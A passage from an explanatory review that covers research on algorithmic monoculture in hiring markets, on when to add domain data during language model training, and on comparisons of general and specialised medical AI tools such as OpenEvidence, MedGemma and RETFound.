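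Hedden and Raghavan question whether decision-makers without a shared algorithm would judge independently. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with non-native accents, so they make some of the same mistakes. In the worked example, the humans have an advantage only because they sometimes disagree. Two humans who always produced the same ranking would hire A with probability 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85, the same as two firms sharing the algorithm.

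They also ran simulations with 1,000 candidates. Firms that each had their own noisy score hired better people than firms that shared a single equally noisy score. Firms that shared the average of all the separate scores did slightly better still, which supports the earlier argument for a single system that combines several algorithms. But separate scores cost money, and a firm may have little reason to pay for its own when a cheap common score is available.

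Hedden and Raghavan think the best objection to monoculture is that it can stop people from learning. Suppose 1,000 people choose one after another between two options with unknown success rates, and each picks whichever has done better so far. If everyone sees the same record, an early run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better option permanently. If they are split into groups with separate records, some group will probably stick with it. In the simulations, more groups meant a better chance that the combined records identified the better option. But online platforms show some less promising results to learn about them, and even a few users who ignore the recommendations can provide the missing information.

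### Applicants can gain from a shared algorithm

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms, where the effects are much larger and applicants have preferences too. There are fewer jobs than applicants, and each applicant has a true value that firms can only estimate. If firms share an algorithm, they all see the same estimate; otherwise each firm makes its own, with independent errors. Each firm makes offers to everyone whose estimate is above its cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. Applicants' preferences between firms are random, so in equilibrium every firm has the same cutoff.

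To be hired, an applicant needs at least one estimate above the cutoff. A shared algorithm gives each applicant only one estimate, while separate algorithms give them one per firm. Separate estimates therefore give everyone more chances, but the number of jobs is fixed, so the cutoff has to rise. If very large errors are rare enough and there are many firms, almost everyone's highest estimate exceeds their true value by about the same amount. Firms that estimate separately therefore hire almost exactly the best applicants, even though each firm's own estimates are poor and the firms don't share information.

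In several simulations, Peng and Garg assume that true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, errors are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and there are jobs for half the applicants. With these settings, the probabilities are easy to work out for a very large number of firms.

| Applicant's true percentile | Hired, shared estimate | Gets first choice, shared estimate | Hired, separate estimates | Gets first choice, separate estimates |
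|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40th | 40% | 40% | About 0% | About 0% |
| 60th | 60% | 60% | About 100% | About 10% |
| 90th | 90% | 90% | About 100% | About 40% |

Firms do better with separate estimates. The average true value of the people they hire is 0.75, compared with 0.67 with a shared estimate. Applicants as a group do better with the shared estimate. The same number get jobs either way, but with a shared estimate anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm, so half of all applicants end up at their favourite firm, compared with about one in eight with separate estimates. An applicant at the 40th percentile should clearly prefer the shared algorithm. For an applicant at the 60th percentile, separate estimates offer a safe job at some firm, while a shared estimate offers a riskier chance of a job at their favourite.

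When firms make separate estimates, people also benefit from applying to more of them, since each application is another chance at a high estimate. With a shared estimate, extra applications make no difference. This matters for fairness because, in US college admissions in 2021–22, students who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

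The claim about first choices assumes that the shared estimate is as accurate as the separate ones, and the firms' advantage from separate estimates depends on how often extreme errors occur. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, showed that if very large errors are common enough, the result reverses, and independent evaluation in a large market amounts to choosing at random. Roughly, the jobs then go to the applicants who were most overestimated. The model also assumes that every job gets filled, but firms that all pursue the same few people may leave posts empty. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) models the related problem of how firms should choose interviewees when they all see the same score.

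Averages can also hide differences between groups. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2025) models colleges whose rankings can agree more about some groups of students than others. This could happen if colleges rely on the same data and the data is more informative about some people than others. When agreement about one group rises, more students in every group get their first choice, but students in that group are more likely to end up with no place. The rankings can have this effect even if each one, taken alone, treats the groups identically.

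### Training predictors that fail on different cases

Developers who share data might still avoid shared errors by training their models differently. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) worked out how much this can help. In their setting, k firms share one dataset, and each needs an accurate yes-or-no predictor. The aim is for the k predictors to rarely all be wrong about the same case. If one training run gets a given case wrong with probability q, predictors trained on k separate datasets would all get it wrong with probability qᵏ.

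How close the firms can get to this with one dataset depends on why a predictor goes wrong. The dataset may happen to lack the relevant examples, or it may be fine but the training run had an unlucky seed, the number that fixes its random choices.

If the dataset causes the failures, only more data helps. Suppose one in 1,000 people is a certain kind of qualified applicant. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, and every predictor trained on that sample may then reject all such applicants, however often the firms retrain. Reducing that chance to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600 people. Cohen and colleagues proved that for some problems, whatever the training method, the dataset has to grow in proportion to log(1/γ) to push the chance of joint failure on a particular case below γ. The proof assumes that a perfect predictor exists and that k is less than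 1/(2ε), where ε is the error rate allowed for each predictor.

If the seed is at fault, retraining on the same data can help, as long as the training method is replicable. This means that with the same seed and two different random datasets, the method gives the same prediction on a case with probability at least 1 − ρ. It may seem odd that stability should produce variety. But if changing the dataset hardly ever changes the prediction, most errors must come from the seed, so every new seed is a fresh chance to get the case right. The theorem covers cases where q is below one half. With probability at least 1 − √ρ, the firms draw a dataset for which

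**chance that all k predictors are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ**

With q = 0.05, ρ = 0.0001 and three firms, the limit is about 0.0013, and it holds for at least 99% of datasets. But replicability requires a huge amount of data, and Cohen and colleagues say that giving each firm its own dataset takes less unless the number of firms approaches 1/ρ², which here is 100 million. So the theorem is mainly useful to developers who want replicability for some other reason. Splitting the data is more practical. Two predictors trained on separate halves can have a better worst-case guarantee against joint failure than one predictor trained on everything and used twice.

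An appendix applies the arithmetic from the blurred scans earlier to a shared base model, with a weak base model in place of a hard case. If one base model in ten has derivatives that get a certain case wrong 55% of the time, and the other nine have derivatives that get it wrong 5% of the time, three derivatives of one base model all fail nearly 17 times as often as three derivatives of separately chosen base models. Repeating only the fine-tuning generally won't remove the weakness.

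### What the models leave out

Most of these models compare one identical algorithm with completely independent judgement. Firms that adapt the same base model differently are somewhere in between. Suppose the two firms in the worked example use different derivatives of one base model, each as accurate as the algorithm, and that these produce the same ranking some fraction of the time and independent rankings otherwise. If the rankings were always independent, the firms would hire A with probability 0.89. The firms do worse than two humans only if the derivatives give the same ranking more than 62.5% of the time. How often real derivatives do so has to be measured. In the fertiliser model, buyers face a related risk if the errors of two models are correlated, because switching some farms to the less accurate one may reduce accuracy without adding useful variety.

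*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) models companies that fine-tune the same pre-trained model, and shows that improving this base model can make users worse off. Suppose three companies compete to answer a yes-or-no question, and the right answer is yes for 60% of users. If the base model can't tell users apart, two companies say yes to everyone and the third says no, because 40% of the market is better than a third of it. Every user can then find a company that is right about them. If a better base model identifies a group, half of all users, for whom yes is right 80% of the time, all three companies say yes to that group because the remaining 20% are too few to be worth serving alone. One user in ten now gets a wrong answer from every company, although each company could be more accurate than before. The example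 assumes that users can tell which company is right about them, which is more plausible for film recommendations than for diagnoses.

*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two firms that use algorithms to set prices. When the algorithms make similar predictions, possibly because they use similar pre-trained models, the firms have less reason to undercut each other. Prices therefore stay high, which benefits the firms at their customers' expense.

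These models almost entirely omit lost expertise (claim A). In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, human evaluators make the same kind of random errors as the algorithm, but more of them, and their only advantage is independence. A specialist who reliably spots a rare condition that the algorithm always misses doesn't fit this description, so the model may understate what firms lose by replacing specialists. The closest result is in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI systems that each pool information about one topic or community with a single system that pools everything. Replacing the specialised systems with the general one made learning worse on at least one subject, though learning could improve on others.

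*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how human knowledge could erode over time. In the model, good decisions need both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who make the effort to learn about their own situation also add a little to the shared knowledge. If AI advice is accurate enough, and people readily cut back their own effort in response, the shared knowledge can eventually vanish. This is close to the reverse of claim A, since the advice about particular cases stays good while the general knowledge disappears.

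## Training experiments on adding domain knowledge late

Mundt and colleagues compare a trained model to a finished cake. If this comparison holds, a hospital that fine-tunes a general model on its own records will get a worse tool than if those records had been included in pre-training. Researchers can test this fairly directly by adding the same specialist text early in one model's training and late in another's, then comparing how well each performs in that field.

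Most of these experiments measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen.

### Continued pre-training

A common way to add a field's knowledge late is continued pre-training, in which a developer trains a finished base model further to predict text from one field. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, did this to RoBERTa with biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews. They then fine-tuned each version on two classification tasks from its field and compared it with a RoBERTa fine-tuned without the extra pre-training.

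The extra stage generally improved results more on tasks involving scientific papers, whose vocabulary overlapped least with RoBERTa's original training text. The score for identifying how chemicals and proteins interact rose from 81.9 to 84.2 out of 100, while the score for sorting news stories by topic stayed at 93.9. The largest gain, from 63.0 to 75.4, was in identifying why one computer science paper cites another, but that test had only 139 examples. More training text alone was not enough. When Gururangan and colleagues trained RoBERTa further on text from a field unrelated to the task, it did worse on five of the eight tasks than it did without the extra training.

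So general pre-training had not taught the model everything useful in the specialist text, and adding that text late helped to some degree. But the experiment didn't include a model trained on the papers from the start, so the results can't show how much the delay hurt performance.

Late training can also harm a model's performance on unfamiliar inputs. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied image models, which convert each picture into a set of features that a small classifier uses to produce an answer. Linear probing trains only the classifier. Fine-tuning also changes the features, but mainly for pictures like those in the training set. The classifier adjusts to the altered features and then misclassifies pictures whose features have hardly changed. Across ten datasets, fine-tuning was more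 accurate than linear probing on familiar kinds of image (85% against 83%) but less accurate on unfamiliar kinds (59% against 66%). A hospital that fine-tunes a model on adults' scans might make it worse at reading children's.

Developers can reduce this damage with little extra computation by training only the classifier first, then fine-tuning the whole model. The features then change much less. Kumar and colleagues found that this method was 10 percentage points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar images, and slightly more accurate on familiar ones.

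People often use "forgetting" for several different problems with fine-tuning. Béthune, Grangier and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, distinguish overfitting, where a model fits a small domain dataset so closely that it does worse on new examples, from forgetting, where it loses general knowledge. Overfitting directly limits how well a model learns a field. Forgetting general knowledge may not, since a radiology tool, for example, doesn't need to discuss French poetry. A model can also learn a field well and then lose that knowledge when someone fine-tunes it for another purpose, which matters more for claim A (that building on general models loses domain expertise).

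### The Finetuner's Fallacy

DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) contains the most direct test of early versus late training. The company's researchers trained models with the same design as OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on 200 billion tokens, mostly general web text. They also had about 300 million tokens, roughly 2,500 books' worth, from each of three fields: chemistry, mathematical proofs, and music written in letters and symbols.

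In some runs, between 0.1% and 5% of the pre-training text came from one of these fields, while the comparison runs had none. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the field's data. At 5%, a model had trained on that data about 33 times before fine-tuning began. The researchers let the comparison models train on the data as many times as helped, and tried several learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights), so more repetition at the end would not have closed the gap.

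| Effect of mixing in domain data early | Chemistry | Proofs | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in final domain loss | 0.8% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Reduction in pre-training tokens needed to match late training | 1.40-fold | 1.56-fold | 1.75-fold |
| Share of the gap to a 3-billion-weight model closed | 23% | 133% | 81% |

In music, for example, a model given domain data early needed about 114 billion tokens of pre-training to match a model that was given it late and had 200 billion.

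The last row is hard to compare across fields because the gap to the larger model varied. Dividing the first row by the last suggests that tripling the model's size cut the loss by about 3.5% in chemistry, 2.5% in music and 1.1% in proofs. Early mixing therefore looks best for proofs partly because a bigger model helped so little there. In DatologyAI's announcement, the small model beats the large one on proofs "by 33%", which means 33% of the gap, or roughly 0.4% of the loss.

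In music, a 2% cut in loss was equal to most of the improvement from using a model three times the size. Early mixing also raised accuracy, by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice maths problems and up to 4 on music theory. It gave better results in most of the settings tested, but not all.

Early mixing seems to work mainly by reducing overfitting. During fine-tuning, the models saw only domain data, and their loss on new examples started to rise after about five passes. During pre-training, they saw domain data mixed with general text and could repeat the domain data dozens of times before overfitting became a problem. Even the music model that had already made 33 passes over the music overfitted less during fine-tuning than the model seeing it for the first time.

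Including domain data in pre-training also reduces forgetting. After pre-training, the models with and without domain data predicted general text about equally well. The models without it had more to learn about the new field, so fine-tuning changed them more and they lost more of their general ability.

Late training raised the models' final loss by 1% or 2%, but they still learned chemistry, proofs and music. However, average loss is a poor guide to the errors specialists worry about. A model could predict nearly all of a pathology report correctly but get one word dangerously wrong, and its average loss would barely change.

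The largest model in the study had three billion weights, which is small by current standards. In the music tests, the advantage of early mixing grew with model size, but it is unknown whether it would keep growing in larger models. DatologyAI sells data curation, and its announcement ends by inviting readers to book a call, so the findings need independent support. University researchers have since provided some.

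Early mixing is also of limited use to a hospital, which can't change how someone else's model was pre-trained. It would have to give its data to a base model's developer or train its own model. DatologyAI calculates that pre-training a specialised 1B model costs more at first than fine-tuning a general 3B one, and becomes cheaper overall only after the model has processed about a trillion tokens after deployment.

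### Distance from web text

The gains from mixing domain data into pre-training might depend on how far the field is from ordinary web text. DatologyAI's researchers tested this with English-to-Japanese translation. They trained small models on English and Japanese text, varied the share of Japanese from 0% to 10%, and either mixed translated sentence pairs into pre-training or saved them for fine-tuning. When 10% of the general text was Japanese, early mixing cut the final loss by about 2%. At 0.1%, it cut the loss by about 5%, and reducing the share further made little difference. This is good evidence that distance affects the gains, because the researchers changed only the general text and kept the task fixed.

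It is harder to say how different chemistry, proofs and music are from web text. DatologyAI describes music as the field least like web text, but also calls proofs the furthest from it. Five standard similarity measures all tracked the gains in the Japanese experiment but gave conflicting results for these three fields. One measure placed music closest to web text, although music gained the most from early mixing.

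The only measure that correctly ranked the three fields by how much early training helped was how badly the late-trained model did after fine-tuning. This is close to circular, because it amounts to saying that early training helps most where late training has gone badly. A measure also has a one in six chance of ranking three fields correctly by luck.

In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million weights and gave each one only 4 million tokens of maths, code or instructions with example answers. Moving some of this domain data earlier in training helped with maths and instructions but not with code, even though code was the furthest from the general text, which had been filtered to exclude it.

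Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, found nearly the opposite. Midtraining means adding specialised text partway through pre-training while keeping some general text in the mix. In a model with a billion weights, adding code this way cut the loss on a Python dataset by 13% after fine-tuning, and adding maths cut the loss on maths problems by 10%. It made almost no difference for science questions or general conversation, which are closer to web text.

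The amount of data may explain the conflict, since Liu and colleagues had 196 billion tokens of code and Kotha and Liang had only 4 million tokens. Liu and colleagues' comparison also doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. Their midtrained model was trained on a lot of code that the ordinary model wasn't, so some of the 13% comes from the extra code.

### How late is too late

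In a second set of experiments, Liu and colleagues better separated the effects of timing and quantity by varying both the share of code and when they started adding it in a run of 128 billion tokens. A mix with 80% code worked best when they started after about 12 billion tokens. When they waited until 105 billion, the 80% mix did much worse than one with 10%, so using a larger share of code did not make up for starting late.

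In another comparison, one model with 160 million weights was trained on a mix with 20% code from early on, and another switched entirely to code after 83 billion tokens. The late model was trained on about twice as much code in total. After fine-tuning, loss on Python was 2.134 for the early model, 2.219 for the late model and 2.314 for a model previously trained only on web text. Adding code late therefore gave about half the benefit of adding it early. In a similar comparison for maths, adding it late gave less than a tenth of the benefit.

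The cake analogy fits the maths results better than the code results, but both come from very small models. The models that got domain data late also stopped training on general text altogether, which may have hurt them as much as the timing did.

Adding domain data early can hurt a model when the field has little data. DatologyAI's researchers repeated their music experiment with 30 million tokens instead of 300 million. In long runs, the models saw this data so many times that they overfitted before fine-tuning began. Adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens worked better. With 3 million tokens, even this repeated the data too often. The paper's advice to add domain data "as early in training as possible" therefore doesn't suit a field with little written material, such as research on a rare disease.

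Some of the handicap may come more from the learning rate than from when a model is first trained on the field. Developers usually shrink the learning rate almost to zero towards the end of pre-training, and anyone who fine-tunes the finished model has to raise it again. Kotha and Liang compared this with a single continuous schedule in which the domain data still came last, but while the learning rate was falling. To do as well, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 2.8 times as much instruction data, 6.4 times as much maths data and 9.9 times as much code.

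Given these large differences, Kotha and Liang ask developers to publish a version of each base model from before the final drop in the learning rate, which should be easy to do. An outside team could then add its data under better conditions, even if it had no say in the rest of pre-training.

### What the fine-tuner can do

Teams that have only the finished model can still use replay, which means mixing some general text back in during fine-tuning. Developers normally do this to protect general knowledge, but according to *Domain Adaptation of Foundation LLMs for e-Commerce* (2025), it only partly prevents forgetting.

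 *Domain Adaptation of Foundation LLMs for e-Commerce* bases this on earlier studies of continued pre-training.

Kotha and Liang found that replay can also make a model better at the new field. To reach the same loss without replay, their small models would have needed 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much maths data and 1.09 times as much code. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, replay raised accuracy by up to 4.5% on navigating websites and by 2% on questions in Basque. They didn't have Llama's original training data, so they used similar public text, as most outside teams would have to.

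*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for medicine. A fine-tuning set of about two-thirds general instructions and one-third medical questions gave slightly better results on medical questions than an equally large set of medical questions alone. In DatologyAI's music tests, however, mixing in music data early with no replay still beat training on it late with 10% replay.

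### Losing the field's knowledge again

A model may lose its knowledge of a field during later fine-tuning. For example, a developer might train a base model in medicine, and a hospital might then fine-tune it to write letters in the house style. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, reproduced this sequence with small models. They pre-trained the models on web text, trained them on music until they stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. For some of the models, pre-training also included one pass through some or all of the music data.

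Before the chemistry stage, early exposure made almost no difference to the loss on music. Afterwards, the models with more early exposure had kept more of their musical ability. A developer who tested two such models at release would find them about equally good and could not tell which would keep more of its musical ability after further training.

The first of these findings seems to conflict with DatologyAI's 2% gain in music, but Feng and colleagues allowed at most one pass over the music during pre-training, while DatologyAI's models made up to 33. Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University worked on both papers.

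Feng and colleagues then fixed the total amount of music, so that every model saw each piece exactly once. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the best results immediately after that stage, but moving some of it into pre-training gave better results after the models were later trained on chemistry. Developers may therefore have to choose between a model that performs as well as possible now and one that performs better after further training.

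The explanation uses a simplified mathematical network. If pre-training includes none of the field's data, the network can learn the field later only by reworking features that general text also uses. Training on a third subject then reworks the same features and undoes the learning. With early exposure to the field, the network develops separate features for it, and later training on other subjects doesn't change them. In this network, a feature that is missing after pre-training can never appear. Real networks may be more flexible, so the proof shows how the effect could arise but doesn't establish that this is the cause.

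### Longer pre-training and larger models

General pre-training may make a model harder to adapt if it goes on long enough. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues took versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but up to 3% worse afterwards.

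To find out why, they trained much smaller models and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning also disturbs the weights, and past some point the extra damage outweighs the benefit of more pre-training. Much of the loss was in general ability, but at high learning rates the models also got worse at the task they were being tuned for.

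Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in a model with seven billion weights, at least up to 3 trillion tokens. Developers have trained models of similar size on far more tokens (15 trillion for Llama 3 8B), so the effect could still appear in those models. It also depends on how the developer fine-tunes the model. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage when training moves gradually from general text to the new task. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes changes to pre-training that make a model less fragile.

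Late training has worked on some larger models. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025) cites FinPythia-6.9B, which gained an average of 8.3 percentage points on financial tasks from extra training equal to about 8% of its original pre-training, and kept its general abilities. Zhao, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training*, improved the scores of models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on exams for fitness professionals, also without losing general ability. Neither project trained a matching model with the domain material included in pre-training, so these models may still fall short of what earlier training would have achieved.

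Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) note in *IKnow* that simply continuing to pre-train a model that already follows instructions makes it worse at following them. But poor results can come from the method as well as the timing. The technique in *ADEPT* (2025) copies the layers that matter least for general ability and trains parts of the copies at different rates. It beat ordinary continued pre-training by up to 5.58% on maths and medical tests, though both methods added the knowledge late.

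Work in materials science hints that a stronger base model isn't always easier to specialise. The *LLaMat* project continued pre-training Llama 2 and Llama 3 on 30 billion tokens of materials science text, and at first found the Llama 3 version better at extracting information from papers. In later tests, the version built on the older, weaker Llama 2 did unexpectedly well, and the researchers suggested that Llama 3's much longer pre-training had made it more rigid. The two base models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that longer pre-training was the reason.

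## Head-to-head tests of general and specialised models

Most of the training experiments used small research models, but a hospital choosing software wants to know whether a finished medical model beats a finished general one. If general models lack domain expertise (claim A), specialised models should usually win.

The implications of a specialised model beating a general one depend on how the developer specialised it. Some developers pre-train a model entirely on data from one field. If that model wins, the general model probably lacked something useful. Others start from a general base model and train it further, so their specialised model is a derivative too. If that model wins, the result suggests that the base model lacked something and that further training could add at least part of it. Commercial products may combine a model with a search engine, hidden instructions and a layout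 that suits the users, and any of these could explain a win.

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reports that clinical models with only 345 million parameters clearly beat general models that were only prompted, even when the clinical models were fine-tuned on few labelled examples. But fine-tuning is itself an advantage over prompting, so clinical pre-training may explain only part of that gap. The paper also reports that models pre-trained on clinical text matched or beat much larger ones pre-trained on general text. General models have improved a great deal since then.

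### Two studies of doctors' questions

In June 2026, two research groups compared general models with OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' questions using medical literature, and reached opposite conclusions. The company says an estimated 40% of physicians use the tool.

The first study, published in *Nature Medicine* by Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at the NYU Langone hospital system, compared two medical AI tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). The general models scored higher on two public benchmarks. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with marking criteria,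 GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

Peer reviewers objected that the general models' training data may have included the answers to public benchmarks. The NYU researchers therefore added 100 real questions from doctors. Three doctors from a pool of 12 marked each answer without knowing which system had written it, and the general models again scored higher than the specialised ones.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. (This is not the group that trained small models on music and then chemistry.) They took 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June. They showed 149 doctors pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own specialties and asked which was better on each of five measures. The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus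 4.8, all with web search turned on.

The main result is a win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. A system that wins as often as it loses scores 0.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Quality of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 |
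| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 |

OpenEvidence also led on completeness and on how easy its answers were to verify, but many of the differences were slight. Doctors rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15%, and about equal in the other 40%. If only "much better" ratings count as wins, OpenEvidence's accuracy lead shrinks from 24.7 points to 9.6.

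OpenEvidence's biggest lead was on sources, which is odd because the doctors in this part of the study saw only the text of each answer, without citations. They may have been reacting to guidelines named in the text or to a general impression of authority. Length also mattered. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer 83% of the time. When its answer was longer, the two scored about even on accuracy, though OpenEvidence still came out ahead.

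### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | NYU Langone study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | An organisation's ChatGPT system | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Doctors who judged answers | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 US states |
| Matching of doctors to questions | None known | By specialty |
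| Method of judging | Scored each answer alone on a four-point scale | Chose between two answers |
| Dispute or tie involving a vendor | OpenEvidence alleges an undisclosed conflict of interest | OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors |

Each group took its real questions from one of the products it was testing, and doctors presumably bring each product the questions they think it handles well. Adam Rodman, a physician who was not involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Many of the OpenEvidence questions are look-ups, such as what size distinguishes a nodule in the lung from a mass.

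The choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, though. Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, where the general models had won easily in the NYU study, and the doctors still preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy by 14 points. The AI judges that marked the NYU benchmarks can't be the whole explanation either. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs as the doctors, they generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, although GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers.

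How the answers were marked may matter more. Under a fixed list of criteria, an answer earns credit for covering the items on the list, while a doctor comparing two answers can decide what is important for that question. The two studies also used different versions of GPT and Claude. Outsiders can't easily resolve this because the NYU researchers have released only a sample of their real questions.

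Both studies have awkward connections to OpenEvidence. The company says the NYU researchers asked for access to its system to help build a competing product, and published their paper after it refused. Oermann stands by the results and says the researchers disclosed their interests as required. None of the researchers in the second study is affiliated with OpenEvidence, and they analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which. But the company helped plan the data collection and emailed 12,000 doctors, of whom 149 finished the survey. About half of the 149 had OpenEvidence accounts. Those without accounts also preferred its answers, but by a smaller margin (22.6 points on accuracy, against 33.8 for account holders).

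The second study is better evidence of which answers doctors like than of what the models know, because OpenEvidence is a finished product for doctors, while the general models received each question with little extra instruction. Feng and colleagues credit "targeted engineering and customization", and accept that better prompts might improve the general models' answers. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

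### Medical training on top of a general model

A cleaner test compares a general model with a version of it that has had extra medical training, such as Google's Gemma and MedGemma. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) gave both models the titles of 81 meta-analyses (papers that combine the results of many studies) and asked them to write the conclusions.

In one condition, the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. In others, they also received abstracts, either those of all the original studies or those a search system found among 25,000. Three other AI models compared each conclusion with the published one and scored it from 0 to 5.

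| What the models received | Gemma | MedGemma | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Title and all the correct abstracts | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |
| Title and search results, five per query | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| Title and search results, ten per query | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |
| Title and falsified abstracts | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Ha and colleagues conclude that documents largely cancel out the benefit of medical training. The first two rows support this, but less firmly than the conclusion suggests. The gap of 0.40 was statistically significant, while the gap of 0.14 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Human raters with medical or biological training scored 20 of the items and found similar gaps of 0.43 and 0.15, but with so few items neither was significant.

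When a search supplied five abstracts per query, MedGemma kept most of its advantage, although the paper reports no significance test for that comparison. Medical training may still help when some of the retrieved studies are irrelevant, as happens in real searches. But documents helped more than medical training did. Gemma with all the correct abstracts beat MedGemma without them, and so did Qwen3 8B with the same abstracts, though it is a general model less than a third the size of either.

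The last row casts the most doubt on the hope that medical training gives a model a specialist's judgement. When Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in every abstract, both models wrote fluent but false conclusions. A specialist would probably have noticed at least some of the false claims.

MedGemma did much worse in a test on photographs of wounds. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (Xue, Quadri and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on pictures of 20 wounds, with 12 questions about each, such as whether it looked infected and which dressing to use. ChatGPT got 72.5% right and Claude 62.1%. Gemma 3 got 33.8%, the smaller version of MedGemma 25.8% and the larger one 17.5%. But HuluMed, another medical model, did better than Gemma 3, with 40.0%.

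The marking scheme counted hedged or unclear answers as wrong. Five of the 12 questions ask for a yes or no, so guessing at random on those and skipping the rest would score about 21% on average, more than the larger MedGemma scored. Its score therefore probably reflects vague and rambling answers as well as missing knowledge. Claude also lost marks for hedging advice that was often correct. Still, some of MedGemma's mistakes were serious. For several wounds caused by poor blood supply, it recommended cutting away tissue before restoring blood flow.

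### Retinas and tissue slides

Researchers can compare image models more fairly because they can practically fine-tune many of them in the same way. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) did this for four retinal image tasks in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* They compared RETFound, a family of models pre-trained on retinal images, with general image models, mainly ones pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday pictures.

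The table gives three measures, all out of 100. Accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly. AUROC measures how well a model ranks images that belong in a category above images that don't. F1 combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct. Here, F1 weights rare and common categories equally. In each cell, the first figure is for the best general model on that measure and the second is for RETFound.

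| Task | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight categories of retinal scan | 97.96 / 97.29 | 99.91 / 99.91 | 97.97 / 97.29 |
| Diabetic macular oedema (swelling) | 99.24 / 99.06 | 99.97 / 99.96 | 99.24 / 99.05 |
| Severity of diabetic retinopathy | 69.61 / 71.15 | 92.02 / 93.23 | 70.20 / 69.98 |
| Glaucoma | 93.19 / 92.57 | 98.06 / 98.28 | 87.15 / 86.74 |

RETFound had the highest accuracy only on diabetic retinopathy, the hardest of the four tasks. Isztl and colleagues conclude that specialised pre-training is worthwhile only for fine distinctions where some categories are much rarer than others. The other measures don't fully support this. RETFound also led on glaucoma by AUROC, and it didn't have the highest F1 on any task, including diabetic retinopathy, though an advantage on rare grades of disease should show up in F1.

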